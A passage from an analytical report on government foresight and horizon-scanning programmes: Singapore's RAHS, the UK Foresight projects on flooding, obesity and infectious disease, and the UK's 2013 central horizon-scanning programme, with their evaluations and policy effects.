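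The 2009 influenza pandemic came five years after the launch of RAHS. The Public Service Division's history, which puts Singapore's response down to SARS, describes the programme at length but mentions no alert from the software. In his January 2010 essay, published a few months into the pandemic, Ho asks why officials were "still not fully adept in anticipating the future" despite new tools like RAHS. He answers that people discount distant risks, favour evidence that fits what they already believe, and often have no incentive to pay for protection. He is probably right, and it is striking that the programme's founder wrote this, since software can do little about any of these problems.

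Some successes may be secret. Choo and Fergnani call Singapore's foresight system an exemplary yet "classified" case, and a security secretariat would have good reason not to disclose that it had detected a terrorist plot. Secrecy is a less convincing defence for epidemics, because a government that spotted one early would usually be happy to say so.

### COVID-19 as a test

The best evidence on scanning for pandemics is the Singapore Prime Minister's Office's *White Paper on Singapore's Response to COVID-19* (2023). It draws on an internal review by Ho himself, which included interviews with ministers and civil servants. Ho was an insider, but the White Paper openly describes several failures.

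On 31 December 2019 the health ministry noticed media reports of severe pneumonia cases in Wuhan. Such clusters were "not uncommon", so the ministry took modest precautions at first. It alerted emergency departments and infectious disease specialists, and began checking the temperatures of travellers from Wuhan. As the disease spread to other countries, the government set up a taskforce of ministers on 22 January, a day before Singapore confirmed its first case.

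This was successful horizon scanning by the health ministry, but the White Paper's account of those weeks does not mention RAHS. The software may have helped without being mentioned, though none of the steps required more than a specialist who reads the news. It also mattered that the ministry that noticed the outbreak was responsible for epidemics and could act without persuading anyone else.

Much of Singapore's readiness for COVID-19 came from its experience of SARS, so the country needed no weak signal to prompt its preparations. After SARS, the government established a national public health laboratory in 2009 and a centre for infectious diseases in 2019. The laboratory developed a COVID-19 test from the genetic sequence that China released, and health officials already had systems for tracing patients' contacts. By the end of 2022, less than 0.1% of recorded cases in Singapore had been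 fatal, compared with about 1% worldwide. Vaccination and hospital care explain much of the difference, and countries count cases differently, but the early preparation surely helped.

Planners also drew some wrong lessons from SARS. The outbreak had been short, regional and largely confined to hospitals, so they kept most stockpiles of medical equipment in hospitals and assumed that a pandemic would last a few months. They also assumed that Singapore could keep buying what it needed from at least its own region. In 2020 other countries banned exports of masks, and the national stockpile was too small for everyone to wear one daily. The Prime Minister's Office concludes that the government "had not adequately challenged certain assumptions". This is the most damaging finding for Singapore's foresight system, because pandemics were already on its list of risks and challenging assumptions was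 one of its main purposes.

The worst outbreak was in the dormitories that house migrant workers. When the first case appeared there on 8 February 2020, officials followed procedures from SARS, believing that people without symptoms could not spread the virus. Workers with coughs and fevers had gone to various clinics and charities, and nobody had combined their records. The government did not know which block a worker lived in, because only the dormitory operators held that information. By the end of the year, nearly half of the roughly 300,000 residents had caught the virus, although only two died. The Prime Minister's Office thinks officials should have tested samples of residents earlier. Sewage testing, which Singapore had developed for other purposes, later proved a very useful warning system in the dormitories.

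A government can thus detect an outbreak in Wuhan within days and still miss one in its own suburbs. A catastrophic-risk office would need to know where vulnerable people are in its own country as well as what is happening abroad, and someone has to collect that information before an emergency.

The pandemic also produced the clearest example of horizon scanning that led to spending. In April 2020 the government set up a group to plan for vaccines and treatments. The group scanned for vaccines that might become available quickly and chose two candidates from each of five technologies. In June the government signed an advance agreement with Moderna, whose vaccine was still in the second of three trial phases, and twelve weeks later it signed one with Pfizer-BioNTech. Both vaccines worked. Many other scans have no visible result, but this one succeeded because the group knew which decision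 it had to inform and the government was ready to pay, conditions that are much easier to meet once a disaster has started.

The White Paper promises a separate forward-planning team for future pandemics, because officials running an emergency have no time to ask what might happen next. The government evidently did not think it already had such a team, nineteen years after launching RAHS. It also decided to bring its public health expertise together in a dedicated centre (US-ASEAN Business Council, *Singapore to Set Up Dedicated Center for Public Health*). The Singapore government's *Singapore Pandemic Preparedness and Response Framework* (2025) treats horizon scanning as one method of disease surveillance, alongside risk assessment, mathematical modelling and forward planning. In July 2026, Singapore's Communicable Diseases Agency co-hosted a workshop on assessing pandemic risk (National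 Academy of Medicine, 2026). Health specialists now seem to do most of the scanning for epidemics.

### Surveillance

Critics have mostly paid more attention to what RAHS might collect than to whether it worked. Harris portrays Singapore as a laboratory for mass surveillance and calls its privacy laws "virtually nonexistent" by American standards. He suggests that the SARS simulation may have used private messages, financial data, travel records and medical information without consent or court approval. The Glass Room's *The Risk Assessment and Horizon Scanning (RAHS)*, an exhibition entry, describes the programme as nationwide information collection and stresses that it grew out of Poindexter's system, which the United States never adopted.

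Ho refused to tell Harris what data the simulation had used. Officials have otherwise mostly responded by describing RAHS as an aid for policy analysts. That description is plausible, since the projects Chew listed were about broad trends, whereas Poindexter wanted to find individual plotters. Harris raises the possibility that private records were used but does not show that they were. Officials could settle the matter by publishing a list of the system's data sources, but neither Ho's essay nor Chew's interview contains one.

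A general assurance may not be enough. During the pandemic the government promised that TraceTogether, its contact-tracing app, would use people's data only for contact tracing. It then emerged in parliament that the police could obtain the data for criminal investigations. The government brought in a law to restrict this to serious offences, and the Prime Minister's Office accepts that the error damaged public trust. TraceTogether was separate from RAHS, but any office that wants personal data to detect catastrophes will face the same suspicion, and would do better to have legal limits in place before it collects any.

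### The programme in 2026

It is unclear whether RAHS still exists. In July 2026 the NSCS still said that part of its job was to work with agencies to anticipate and identify emerging security risks, but its description of itself did not mention RAHS. Staff at the Centre for Strategic Futures, who once depended on RAHS for scanning, now search newsletters and social media themselves. The government may have renamed the programme, absorbed it into other security work or closed it. A country considering a similar programme therefore cannot easily find out whether Singapore thought RAHS was worth keeping.

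## The UK Foresight projects of 2002 to 2007

Researchers have studied the results of British foresight much more closely than those of Singapore's. Britain's Foresight programme began in 1994 and from 2002 carried out large studies of single subjects such as flooding, obesity and infectious disease. Evaluators later tried to trace the effects of these projects through strategies, budgets and press coverage. They found that one project had helped to raise a national budget and that hardly anyone in government remembered some of the others.

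### The project model

*From flood science to flood policy* (Penning-Rowsell, Evans and colleagues, 2013) reports that the early Foresight programme relied on seminars and had run into difficulty by 2000. David King, who became the government's chief scientific adviser that year, replaced the seminars with research projects that mostly looked 10 to 50 years ahead. His office was then part of the Department of Trade and Industry.

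King commissioned the projects, but another department sponsored each one, on the understanding that it would take over the results. A small lead expert group, mostly academics, ran the research. It commissioned specialists, sometimes fifteen or more, to review the evidence in their own fields, and worked with consultants to write scenarios. The final reports set out evidence and options but generally avoided recommendations, because departments disliked taking instructions from outsiders. Instead, departments and other organisations agreed an action plan that listed what each would do next.

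The Cabinet Office's *Government Response to the Public Administration Select Committee’s Second Report* (2007) describes the follow-up. A year after the launch, a group of senior stakeholders, chaired by a minister, met again to compare progress with the action plan. Foresight reviewed the project's impact again after three years. Foresight therefore tried to find a risk owner before the research began and to check on progress afterwards, which most foresight units do not do systematically.

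The work also had some independence. In his foreword to the Office of Science and Technology's *Future Flooding* (2004), the summary of the best-known project, King stresses that the findings are not government policy. This separation from policy let officials discuss options their own departments would have found too sensitive to raise. The flooding project took 18 months and cost about £1 million, roughly three times as much as a typical study by the National Audit Office, which checks how well the government spends its money.

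### The 2008 evaluation

In early 2008 Foresight commissioned a team at the London School of Economics to assess eight of its projects. *The impact and value of the Foresight research programme* (Dunleavy, Bastow and Tinkler, 2008) drew on about fifty interviews with researchers and users, an online survey, a press archive search and Foresight's own one-year reviews. The team also counted references to each project on government, university and other websites. They sorted the projects into four tiers.

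| Impact | Projects | Main results that Dunleavy and colleagues traced |
|---|---|---|
| Major and consistent across most sectors | Future Flooding (2004); Tackling Obesities (2007) | National strategies on both subjects, more money for flood defence, a new obesity research centre |
| Major but inconsistent | Infectious Diseases (2006); Brain Science, Addiction and Drugs (2005) | A £1.5 million programme to develop disease detectors; for brain science, wide interest but no specific policy |
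| Moderate in some sectors | Cognitive Systems (2002); Cyber Trust and Crime Prevention (2004); Intelligent Infrastructure (2006) | Mostly new academic research |
| Low or uncertain | Exploiting the Electromagnetic Spectrum (2004) | Possibly some use by the defence ministry |

The tiers partly reflect how well known each project was. Brain Science is in the second tier because many government websites mentioned it, although the evaluators found no major effect on policy. Many of the interviewees had worked on the projects they were judging, and most survey respondents were academics. About half of the respondents agreed that the Foresight model worked well, and about one in ten disagreed.

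Foresight also paid for the evaluation, which gave the evaluators some reason to be lenient. But the report was confidential at first, and it includes harsh criticism. One interviewee said that Foresight was a joke to a lot of people, and another said that some of the commissioned papers were "rubbish". The evaluators also tried to check the researchers' claims with the officials who were supposed to have used the work, and most of the claims held up.

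By the stricter test of direct influence, two of the eight projects clearly helped shape a national strategy, and only the flooding project changed the Treasury's spending plans. Even so, neither of Singapore's units has a success as well documented as the flooding project.

### Future Flooding

The flooding project examined how the risks of flooding and coastal erosion in the UK might change over the next 100 years, and how the government and companies could best respond. The team spent its first four months, from October 2002, settling the scope and choosing the main drivers of risk before it commissioned detailed studies. About 60 experts took part.

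The Foresight project on flooding divided the flooding system into sources, pathways and receptors. Sources are the weather that starts a flood, such as a storm surge, pathways are the routes the water takes, such as river channels and streets, and receptors are the things it damages, such as houses. Experts then judged how much each of 19 drivers, including rainfall, sea level, new building and national wealth, could multiply the risk. The team fed these judgements into a computer model of national flood risk developed by the Environment Agency, and used it to produce maps and estimates of damage.

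Nobody could predict how Britain would develop over a century, so the team used four scenarios. These varied along two axes, from consumerist to community-minded values and from national and local power to power held by international institutions. The team assigned each scenario a different level of greenhouse gas emissions. "World Markets", for example, combined fast economic growth with high emissions, while "Local Stewardship" had slow growth and fairly low emissions.

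Floods already caused about £1.4 billion of damage in an average year. If policies and spending stayed the same, annual losses would rise by the 2080s in every scenario, by less than £1 billion under Local Stewardship and by around £27 billion under World Markets. National Enterprise had the largest loss as a share of national income because it combined fairly high emissions with weak growth, while the richer economy of World Markets could absorb much of its loss.

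Some users later complained that pairing each social scenario with only one climate scenario made it hard to tell which of the two caused the damage. The team separated them once, by running the World Markets scenario with low emissions instead of high ones. Damage from river and coastal flooding fell from about £21 billion a year to £15 billion.

The team also studied around 120 possible responses, from higher sea walls to limits on building in flood plains. No single response was enough, but a combination could cut river and coastal damage in the worst scenario from about £20 billion a year to £2 billion, which was still double the level at the time. The engineering would cost between £22 billion and £75 billion by the 2080s, depending on the scenario. In the "Global Sustainability" scenario, relying on engineering alone would cost £52 billion. Combining it with other measures would reduce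 the engineering cost to £22 billion, but the team could not work out what those measures would cost. Ministers could therefore compare the rough costs of acting and of doing nothing, which is rare in foresight.

### From the flooding report to the flood budget

The environment department, Defra, was already preparing a 20-year flood strategy when the report came out in April 2004, and invited the project's lead expert to join the committee in charge. The consultation paper, *Making space for water*, credits Foresight with drawing attention to the need to plan urban drainage as a whole. Hopkins reported for the environmental news site edie that the consultation was due to close on 1 November 2004, with a strategy to follow in spring 2005.

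Ministers set out the new direction in the UK Government's *First Government Response*, published in March 2005. Its foreword cites two reasons for a new strategy, the recent floods, including those of 1998 and 2000, and the Foresight report. Evaluators date the strategy anywhere from 2004 to 2007. Dunleavy and colleagues put it about 18 months after the project, but they also give the March 2005 date, which is only eleven months after the project.

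Officials told Dunleavy and colleagues that the strategy adopted the project's idea of combining many kinds of response and its estimate of how much money flood defence would need. One official put Foresight's share of the influence at 30 to 40 per cent. Another thought that Defra would eventually have done the same work, though less thoroughly. Much of the method came from Defra and the Environment Agency, which had been modelling flood risk since 2001 and whose data and software the project used.

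Penning-Rowsell and colleagues conclude that the project helped to make the change in policy legitimate and gave it momentum, but did not create it. This is probably close to the truth, because three of the four authors had worked on the project and had reason to claim more.

The effect on spending is the most important claim, and evaluators have often reported it loosely. Dunleavy and colleagues give £800 million in one place as the annual budget for three years and in another as the total for three years. Neither is right. A committee of MPs published the yearly figures in the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee's *Select Committee on Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Fifth Report* (2008). Government spending on flood risk was £600 million in 2007–08, and the plan was to raise it to £650 million, then £700 million, and finally £800 million in 2010–11. At the inflation rate the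 Treasury then forecast, this was a real increase of about 23% over three years. (The 2004 report also contains a figure of £800 million, but that is what the whole UK was already spending in 2003–04 with urban drainage included.)

Foresight's part in the increase is unusually well documented. The Government Office for Science's *Mid-term Review* (2011) quotes the Treasury's 2007 spending review, which linked the rise to the project's findings. Defra's director of water told the MPs that the report had been "heavily influential". The mid-term review is less independent than it looks, because two of its authors had belonged to the project's lead expert group, but the Treasury had little to gain from crediting somebody else's study.

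Other pressures also raised flood spending. According to a written parliamentary answer, Hansard's *HC Deb 21 July 2004 vol 424 c247W* (2004), the government already planned to raise flood spending in England from £478 million in 2004–05 to at least £564 million the next year. It was continuing increases it had decided on in 2002, before the project had produced anything. The environment secretary announced the rise to £800 million on 2 July 2007, after the first of that summer's severe floods. The project surely contributed, but nobody can say how much of the extra money would have come without it.

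The MPs also doubted that the government's target of about £1 billion a year, a figure from the Foresight report, was the right one. Edmund Penning-Rowsell, who had worked on the project, told them that nobody had calculated this figure "in any sophisticated way". The figure also covered only flooding from rivers and the sea. The 2004 report had warned that flooding from overwhelmed drains in towns might become the country's greatest challenge, but it could not estimate the cost with any confidence. In 2008 the Environment, Food and Rural Affairs Committee found that the money for surface water had "not caught up with the facts". The government seems to have funded the part of the warning that came with a definite figure.

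By the mid-term review, a former adviser to the project was complaining that recent budget cuts had ignored the project's recommendations on funding.

### Tackling Obesities

The health department sponsored the obesity project, which finished in October 2007. In January 2008 the government published a national strategy, *Healthy Weight, Healthy Lives*. Lead researchers from the project had also chaired or guided the panels that advised on the strategy, so ideas could pass easily between the two. The health department began to fund a National Obesity Observatory at about £784,000 a year. The observatory planned to organise its work around the project's map of the causes of obesity.

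Interviewees disagreed about how much of this was due to Foresight. An academic who had worked on the report called it a strong blueprint for the strategy, while another wasn't sure how much of it had reached the strategy. Obesity had been a low-key item on the government's agenda for about ten years, and a senior official thought the project had brought the health department extra resources but could not separate its effect from the general rise in concern. The evaluation came only seven months after the report, when a strategy and a new institution were in place but it was much too soon to tell whether either would reduce obesity.

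The project's main argument was that obesity has many causes, spread across food, transport, work and town design, so no single ministry can deal with it. Most of the responsibility still went to the health department, which shows how giving a project to one department can narrow it. Public health experts doubted that the department could bring about such wide changes, partly because it listened more to hospitals and drug companies than to people working on prevention.

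### Infectious diseases

Foresight's study of infectious diseases, published in April 2006, is the closest of the eight projects to catastrophic risk. It followed large outbreaks such as the foot-and-mouth epidemic and treated diseases of plants, animals and people as one problem. Part of the study covered Africa, where the researchers hoped to reduce the risk of serious outbreaks between 2015 and 2030.

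The list of documents in the evaluation shows what the researchers thought worth studying. On future threats, they commissioned papers on human influenza, on the wildlife trade, on travel and migration, on the effects of climate change, and on diseases in China, including those that pass from animals to people. On detection, they examined four technologies:

- software that combines data from many sources to spot an outbreak
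- genetic methods for identifying a new pathogen
- handheld diagnostic devices
- machines that can screen large numbers quickly

After COVID-19 this looks like a very good list. The virus was first identified in China and spread through international travel, and governments badly wanted fast genetic analysis, quick tests and the ability to screen huge numbers of people. One person the evaluators interviewed expected that people would one day diagnose themselves, as millions did with home tests in 2021. Yet in March 2020, fourteen years after a government study of mass screening, Britain stopped testing most people with symptoms outside hospital, largely because it could not process enough tests.

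The project's results were much smaller than the problem. The main one was the Biochip, a handheld device for diagnosing plant and animal diseases in the field, which received £1.5 million of government money over three years. It compared a sample with the genetic material of about 30,000 known disease strains. A government scientist said that the plant specialists would not have had the idea if they hadn't been spending time with experts on animal and human health. The project therefore influenced the work directly, and the Biochip shows how useful new contacts can be. But new diseases matter most for catastrophic risk, and a chip that tests for known diseases may miss a new one unless it closely resembles one of them.

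The project did not feed directly into any prominent government strategy. The African work produced contacts with the African Union, but an academic involved said the team lacked the capacity to follow through. The Department for International Development took no part, although a large share of the project was about Africa. The project also received little press coverage. The evaluators found six articles that mentioned it, compared with 70 for the flooding project and 89 for the obesity project.

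The report's length can't have helped. It had 68 parts and ran to more than 3,000 pages, including 529 for the paper on immunological techniques alone. The researchers did commission papers on governance and on how the public perceives risk, so the critic who called the report "a technical fix" with no social science or economics went too far. But most of the effort went into detection, and a country that detects a pandemic early also needs protective equipment, spare hospital beds and a way to help infected people stay at home.

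The two projects identified real dangers from flooding and pandemics more than a decade ahead. For flooding, the Treasury had an estimate of future losses and a rough annual budget to aim for, and it planned to add £200 million a year. The evaluation records no comparable budget for pandemics. Floods had also damaged British towns several times in a decade, while Britain had no recent pandemic of its own to remember.

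### A project that faded

The Intelligent Infrastructure project of January 2006 examined how technology might change transport over the coming decades. The project's researchers were positive about its effects. One told the evaluators that the transport department had worked the scenarios into its business planning, but the evaluators could not find anyone in the department to confirm this. A joint research programme did follow the project, and the department committed about £1.6 million to it.

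Elsewhere, the project had almost disappeared within two years. The evaluators found no mention of it in the mainstream press or on the websites of local authorities, which manage many of the roads in question. A local official remembered it as "a bit of a five minute wonder" and thought that the one-year review had achieved little. Foresight's follow-up system could evidently record that a project was fading without doing much to revive it.

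Politics may have played a part. The obvious policy question was whether to charge drivers for using the roads, which was very controversial at the time. Researchers said that Foresight tended to deflect journalists' questions about it, leaving the researchers to comment on their own.

### Why some projects led to action

Timing was the explanation interviewees gave most readily. The flooding and obesity projects both finished shortly before the government published a strategy on the same subject, when officials were looking for evidence and had not yet settled their plans. This explanation is convincing, but it weakens the case for Foresight's influence, because a department about to publish a strategy has already decided to act. Good timing is also harder to arrange for an extreme risk, because no department may be planning a strategy on it.

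The evaluators put at least as much weight on a clear question. In the weaker projects, the core team commissioned a wide range of reviews before deciding what it wanted to know. The reviews differed in style and subject, and nobody could combine them. One lead researcher admitted that about fifteen commissioned reviews had played little or no part in the final report. The flooding team avoided this by spending four months on its questions and then dividing the work into four or five large pieces. A clear question also makes for a shorter report, and officials praised the flooding team for reducing its findings to a few messages. However, the unfocused infectious disease project still got further than several more focused ones, so a clear question can't be essential.

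Having a departmental home may matter more. Defra and the Environment Agency took on flooding, the health department took on obesity, and Defra's laboratories took on the Biochip. The electromagnetic spectrum study had no obvious owner, and an interviewee said that the follow-up had been neglected. Involving departments early helped, even when they were reluctant. Some researchers had the impression that Defra was only tolerating the flooding project at first, perhaps because it resented outsiders examining its policies. Because the report made no recommendations, Defra's officials could later treat the ideas as their own.

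Interviewees also stressed the authority of the chief scientific adviser. Sir John Harman, who chaired the Environment Agency when the flooding report came out, recalled King's "missionary zeal" on the subject. But King's office supported all the projects, so his authority alone cannot explain why some did so much better than others.

These explanations are sensible but not well tested, because they come from comparing eight projects after everyone knew which had succeeded, and several of the supposed causes occurred together. The government has still adopted much of the advice. According to the Government Office for Science's *Foresight projects*, the chief scientific adviser now considers whether a new project has a clear customer, a forthcoming strategy to inform and an identifiable policy outcome.

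### Too cautious about extremes?

Several futures consultants told Dunleavy and colleagues that Foresight was too timid. One said that it made a "cardinal error" by averaging the views it collected instead of taking the extreme ones. Others blamed its reliance on established academics, who they thought were poorly equipped to imagine a very different future. They said companies would rather ask doctoral students at the leading science universities.

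Officials and some researchers replied that a government needs solid information to base its investments on, and that officials will stop listening to an adviser who deals in wild possibilities. One person in flood management said their investment changed by no more than 1 per cent in any one year. The evaluators leaned towards a compromise in which Foresight would listen to more radical thinkers during the research but keep the final report sober and well evidenced.

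The officials' argument was mostly right for flooding, because flood risk grows over decades, engineers can raise a wall in stages, and the Treasury would probably not have funded anything in response to a study full of remote disasters. Even so, some scientists told the Government Office for Science that the project had examined too narrow a range of uncertainty about the climate. The argument works much less well for a severe pandemic, which moves too fast for gradual spending to keep up, and an average of expert opinion may leave out the outcome that a country most needs to prepare for.

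Caution also affected how the researchers presented their results. An academic told the evaluators that the flooding team had deliberately made its spending figures confusing to avoid causing alarm, in what the academic took to be an unspoken agreement with the Treasury. This is one person's account, and the funding came anyway. But if researchers felt they had to obscure the cost of flood defences, which most voters support, they would feel more pressure to do so when seeking money to prepare for a disaster that has never happened.

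## The UK's central horizon-scanning programme of 2013

Besides the Foresight projects, many British government departments had staff who looked for threats and trends, but nobody at the centre of government had a clear view of what they were doing. In 2012 Jeremy Heywood, the new cabinet secretary and the country's most senior civil servant, asked Jon Day to find out. Day chaired the Joint Intelligence Committee, which assesses intelligence for ministers. The programme that followed put horizon scanning in the Cabinet Office and made Heywood responsible for it. It should have done well if foresight fails mainly because it happens too far from power.

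### What Day found

Day finished his review at the end of 2012, and the government declassified it in January 2013. *New structure to help plan for long term* (Chambers, 2013) quotes Day's complaint of "weak integration between departments and with the policy agenda". Day also wrote that ministers and officials were too absorbed in tactical matters to spend time on issues that might not affect anyone for decades.

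He gave a fuller account that December to the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, which oversees the Government Office for Science. According to the transcript, *Oral evidence* (2013), he had expected to find too few trained people but found no serious shortage. He said that analysts often chose their own subjects and had no particular reader in mind, so the officials who might have used their reports often could not understand them. He described finished reports as "thrown over the wall" to policy teams, with no arrangement for following them up. He also said that most of the rest of the government did not know about an excellent study of global trends produced by the defence ministry.

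By this account, officials could notice and interpret changes well enough but did not get their findings to anyone who needed them. Day therefore proposed a better way to reach senior officials and saw no need for many more analysts.

### The new structure

The programme had three levels. Heywood chaired the Cabinet Secretary's Advisory Group, which chose most of the subjects. Written evidence from HM Government lists the group's members as the top officials of ten departments, the National Statistician and the chief scientific adviser, Mark Walport. Below this group, Day chaired a group of directors who supervised the work. The directors' group was first called the Horizon Scanning Oversight Group and soon became "GOSH".

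Officials from the departments did the scanning in "communities of interest", one for each subject. The first five subjects were emerging technologies, emerging economies, the supply of natural resources, young people's social attitudes, and demographic change. A minister had asked for the work on technologies, and the other four came mostly from a discussion among the permanent secretaries.

Each community collected evidence and wrote a paper of five or six pages. The two senior groups would then question it and could send it back to be redone. In January 2014, Oliver Letwin, the minister for government policy, told the Science and Technology Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2014) that departments were next meant to agree on a common set of scenarios and each report whether it needed to change its plans. The programme had, for example, picked out nine emerging technologies for departments to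 consider, including big data.

The Cabinet Office employed the equivalent of only about two full-time staff on the programme. It could ask departments to think about a subject, but Heywood accepted that they also had to set their own priorities. The technology community had at least 22 member organisations, from the Treasury to the Northern Ireland Executive, because almost everyone had an interest in the subject. Such broad membership is good for sharing information, but it leaves no organisation as the obvious owner of the risk.

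### Why Day copied the intelligence committee

The Joint Intelligence Committee takes reports from several agencies, tests them against one another and gives ministers an agreed assessment. The National Security Council, a committee of ministers, then decides what to do. Day wanted horizon scanning to have the same separation between advice and decisions. He also wanted scans to be challenged in the same way, because nobody had been responsible for testing them before they reached senior officials.

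Letwin gave another reason for choosing Day. Agencies that collect intelligence are badly placed to judge their own work, so the committee assesses it from the customer's side, and he thought horizon scanners needed a similar check. Heywood, who had chosen Day, called this "a very good ex-post rationalisation". He had wanted somebody senior who knew the defence ministry's work and had some time to spare.

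Day considered a single new central organisation that would absorb the Foresight team and the departmental units, but rejected it because he expected more bureaucracy and a bland consensus that everyone could sign. Letwin, too, said that nothing would please him less than a planning department of 300 people in the Cabinet Office. These objections are reasonable, and departments do know their own subjects best, but a central team could be much larger than two people without approaching 300. Without researchers of its own, the programme had little means of studying a danger that no department wanted to examine.

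The comparison with intelligence also has a weakness, because Day could copy the intelligence committee's procedures much more easily than he could create similar demand for horizon scanning. Ministers ask for intelligence because they must make decisions about a war or a terrorist threat, often within days. Few of them urgently need a paper on how young people's attitudes may develop over thirty years.

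### Opportunities before risks

Letwin told the MPs that the programme was mainly about opportunities. The National Security Council already spent most of its time on risks, he said, and he was running a separate review of the country's resilience. That review focused on dangers that were fairly likely and that the government could do more about, such as floods and cyber-attacks. It left out nuclear attack because he thought the government was already doing all it could about it.

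A severe but unlikely catastrophe therefore fitted neither exercise well, although the national risk assessment might still include it. One committee member, Graham Stringer, disagreed with this approach. He argued that nobody in 1994 could have predicted Britain's later population growth from migration, and that the government would do better to concentrate on risks and prepare contingency plans. His argument is stronger for catastrophes than for industrial policy, because a country can store protective equipment without knowing exactly when a pandemic will come.

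### The committee's criticism

The Science and Technology Committee published its report on 4 May 2014. Its summary, *Flawed ‘horizon scanning’ programme an ‘echo chamber’ for Government views* (2014), lists "substantial weaknesses". The new groups consisted entirely of civil servants, and the Foresight team had only a marginal role. The programme had no clear ministerial oversight and no web page of its own.

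The criticism about the lack of outsiders was largely fair. Day had admitted that neither senior group had any outside members and that the first year's work had been internal. Heywood wanted outside experts mainly in the communities of interest, where officials gathered the evidence. That would improve the papers, but civil servants would still choose the subjects and judge the results.

The committee was also right about ministers. The government's written evidence named three ministers as overseeing the programme. In January 2014 it emerged that one of them, Francis Maude, had been "keeping an eye on it" until very recently and that Letwin had just taken over. Heywood had met Letwin about the programme once. Bernard Jenkin, who chaired another Commons committee, had raised a similar problem in April 2013, when he questioned whether the new structure should answer to the cabinet secretary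 rather than to the whole cabinet. Civil servants can agree that a danger is serious, but they usually need a minister's support to move large sums of money towards addressing it.

The complaint about Foresight was already a little out of date, because in March 2014 Heywood had merged the Cabinet Office's small secretariat with the Horizon Scanning Centre in the Government Office for Science. But the larger Foresight projects remained separate, and Letwin himself was not confident that the two programmes were properly connected.

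### The government's reply

The government replied in July in a friendly tone but conceded little on the programme's structure. The Science and Technology Committee's *Government horizon scanning* (2014) contains the reply.

| What the committee wanted | What the government answered |
|---|---|
| Outside views built into the programme | It listed experts already consulted, including the Royal Society, BP and the engineering firm Arup |
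| A web page with details of the groups and minutes of their meetings | Yes to the page, no to the minutes |
| The chief scientific adviser on both senior groups | Yes; Walport already sat on Heywood's group and would co-chair Day's |
| A regular review of each department's horizon scanning | No; it would help departments when it found a problem |
| A new name, the "futures research programme" | No; a change would cause confusion |
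| The Government Office for Science moved to the Cabinet Office | No |

The government withheld the minutes on the grounds that officials need to speculate freely about the future before they form a policy. That is sensible, but without the minutes, outsiders could not see whether the permanent secretaries really challenged the papers.

On the last request, the government saw no compelling reason to move the science office out of the business department, where it was close to the teams for universities, innovation and industry. Walport also reported directly to the cabinet secretary, so the government thought he already had the access he needed.

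### What the programme produced

In December 2014 the programme published papers from its first year on resources, emerging economies, emerging technologies and young people's attitudes, according to the Cabinet Office's *Horizon Scanning* (2014). For the second year, it gathered ideas at a symposium of officials, academics and industry. The Cabinet Office's *Horizon scanning* (2014) describes how Heywood's group cut a list of about twenty topics to the few that affected the most departments.

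The clearest result came from the work on resources, which examined the danger that countries would restrict access to their raw materials. The government set up a group of directors from several departments to carry out its recommendations. This counts as direct influence, but the government's reply does not mention any law or budget that changed afterwards. In the same reply, the government also credited the programme with a better understanding of big data and with progress towards a shared set of population figures.

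The programme spent much of its effort on training. It ran courses for civil servants and published a toolkit in July 2014. People had downloaded the toolkit more than 1,500 times by that November, according to *Written evidence from the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science*.

Civil Service Quarterly's *Horizon scanning* (2016) describes a later event at which more than 100 civil servants spent two days on the future of productivity. They proposed "OAP au pairs", older people who would live with families, and funds through which self-employed workers could invest in new technology. None of the ideas was likely to become policy, by the article's own account. The article cites two examples of horizon scanning that led to spending, a Foresight project on infectious diseases and a Government Office for Science report on internet-connected devices, but neither came from the communities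 of interest.

Day had told the MPs that he would judge the programme by its effect on policy and strategy. Heywood said that if nothing changed after a couple of years, "we will quietly pack up and move on". The public results were limited by either test, though some effects on departments' plans may have been confidential.

### A quiet end

The programme's end date is approximate because the government does not appear to have announced it. The Cabinet Office's *This blog is now closed* (2018) reports that the work moved to another part of the department in 2015. The programme was still active in early 2016, and the Government Office for Science's *Annual Report 2016-17* lists it among the office's main functions, run jointly with the Cabinet Office. The office's *Annual Report 2017-18* lists "Futures and Foresight" instead.

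Heywood's old advisory group lasted a little longer. The Cabinet Office's *Future Policy Network*, an undated page from about 2018 or later, still mentions the group and the programme team. By then a Cabinet Office projects team was acting as the group's secretariat. The programme therefore seems to have lost its separate identity in about 2017 or 2018, some five years after it began, and to have faded away later.

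No official explanation for the programme's end has been found. Heywood may have ended it after applying his own test, or it may have disappeared in a reorganisation. A reorganisation seems more likely, because the advisory group outlived the joint programme, and officials who had judged the whole exercise a failure would probably have closed the group first.

The programme's immediate successor was the Future Policy Network, a group of 13 teams that included the futures staff and specialists in behavioural science, statistics and design. The projects team at its centre worked on the prime minister's priorities and on long-term problems such as loneliness and mental health. That team created the network because innovation teams were often "working in isolation", according to the Government Office for Science's *Working together to design future facing policy* (2018). Day had made a similar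 complaint about horizon scanners six years earlier.

The work is now divided again. The Government Office for Science's *Futures, Foresight and Emerging Technologies* describes a team that offers civil servants training, advice and technology scanning, and works with a separate foresight team in the Cabinet Office. A 2025 guide from the same office still uses Day's definition of horizon scanning and calls his recommendations influential.

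### Did distance from the centre hold Foresight back?

The committee thought the Foresight team's work was excellent but had limited effect on policy because the team was outside the centre of government. Heywood agreed that some brilliant reports had changed little. He wanted to bring scientists closer to policymakers but did not think their office had to move. Letwin rated Foresight's practical value more highly and cited the Thames Barrier, although it opened in 1984, ten years before the Foresight programme began.

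All the Foresight projects came from the same office outside the centre of government, so location cannot explain why the flooding study did so much better than the others. In its 2013 evidence, the government also said that the infectious disease project had played a "pivotal role" in a £55 million investment in diagnostic technology, a far greater influence than the evaluators had found in 2008. The office was also closer to the centre than the committee implied, since the chief scientific adviser reported to the cabinet secretary. The National Audit Office's *A Short Guide to the Government Office for Science* (2017) confirms that this arrangement was still in place in 2017.

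The central programme is a further reason for doubt. It was located where the committee recommended, and the most senior civil servant championed it, yet it left few visible results and did not last. Foresight continued, and the Government Office for Science's *25 Years of Foresight* (2020) lists 28 major projects since 2002 and service under six prime ministers.

The comparison is imperfect because Foresight had about 20 staff when the central programme had two, and a properly staffed team in the Cabinet Office might have achieved much more. A unit's survival also doesn't prove its influence, since a government may keep a unit that is cheap and bothers nobody. Still, being at the centre was clearly not enough. The committee probably gave too much weight to location and too little to Day's own explanation that nobody had asked for the reports or had to respond to them.

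The argument over location is old. The science office was once in the Cabinet Office, and Times Higher Education reported that Bob May, chief scientific adviser in the late 1990s, hoped to move it back. The Labour government of the time had no plans to do so, according to another Times Higher Education report. CaSE, which campaigns for British science, asked for the move again in a 2017 report, which is mentioned in its *Government announcement on strategic direction*. Nobody seems to have studied whether the office had more influence before it left the Cabinet Office, though such evidence would be useful.

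### "Nine or 10" earlier attempts

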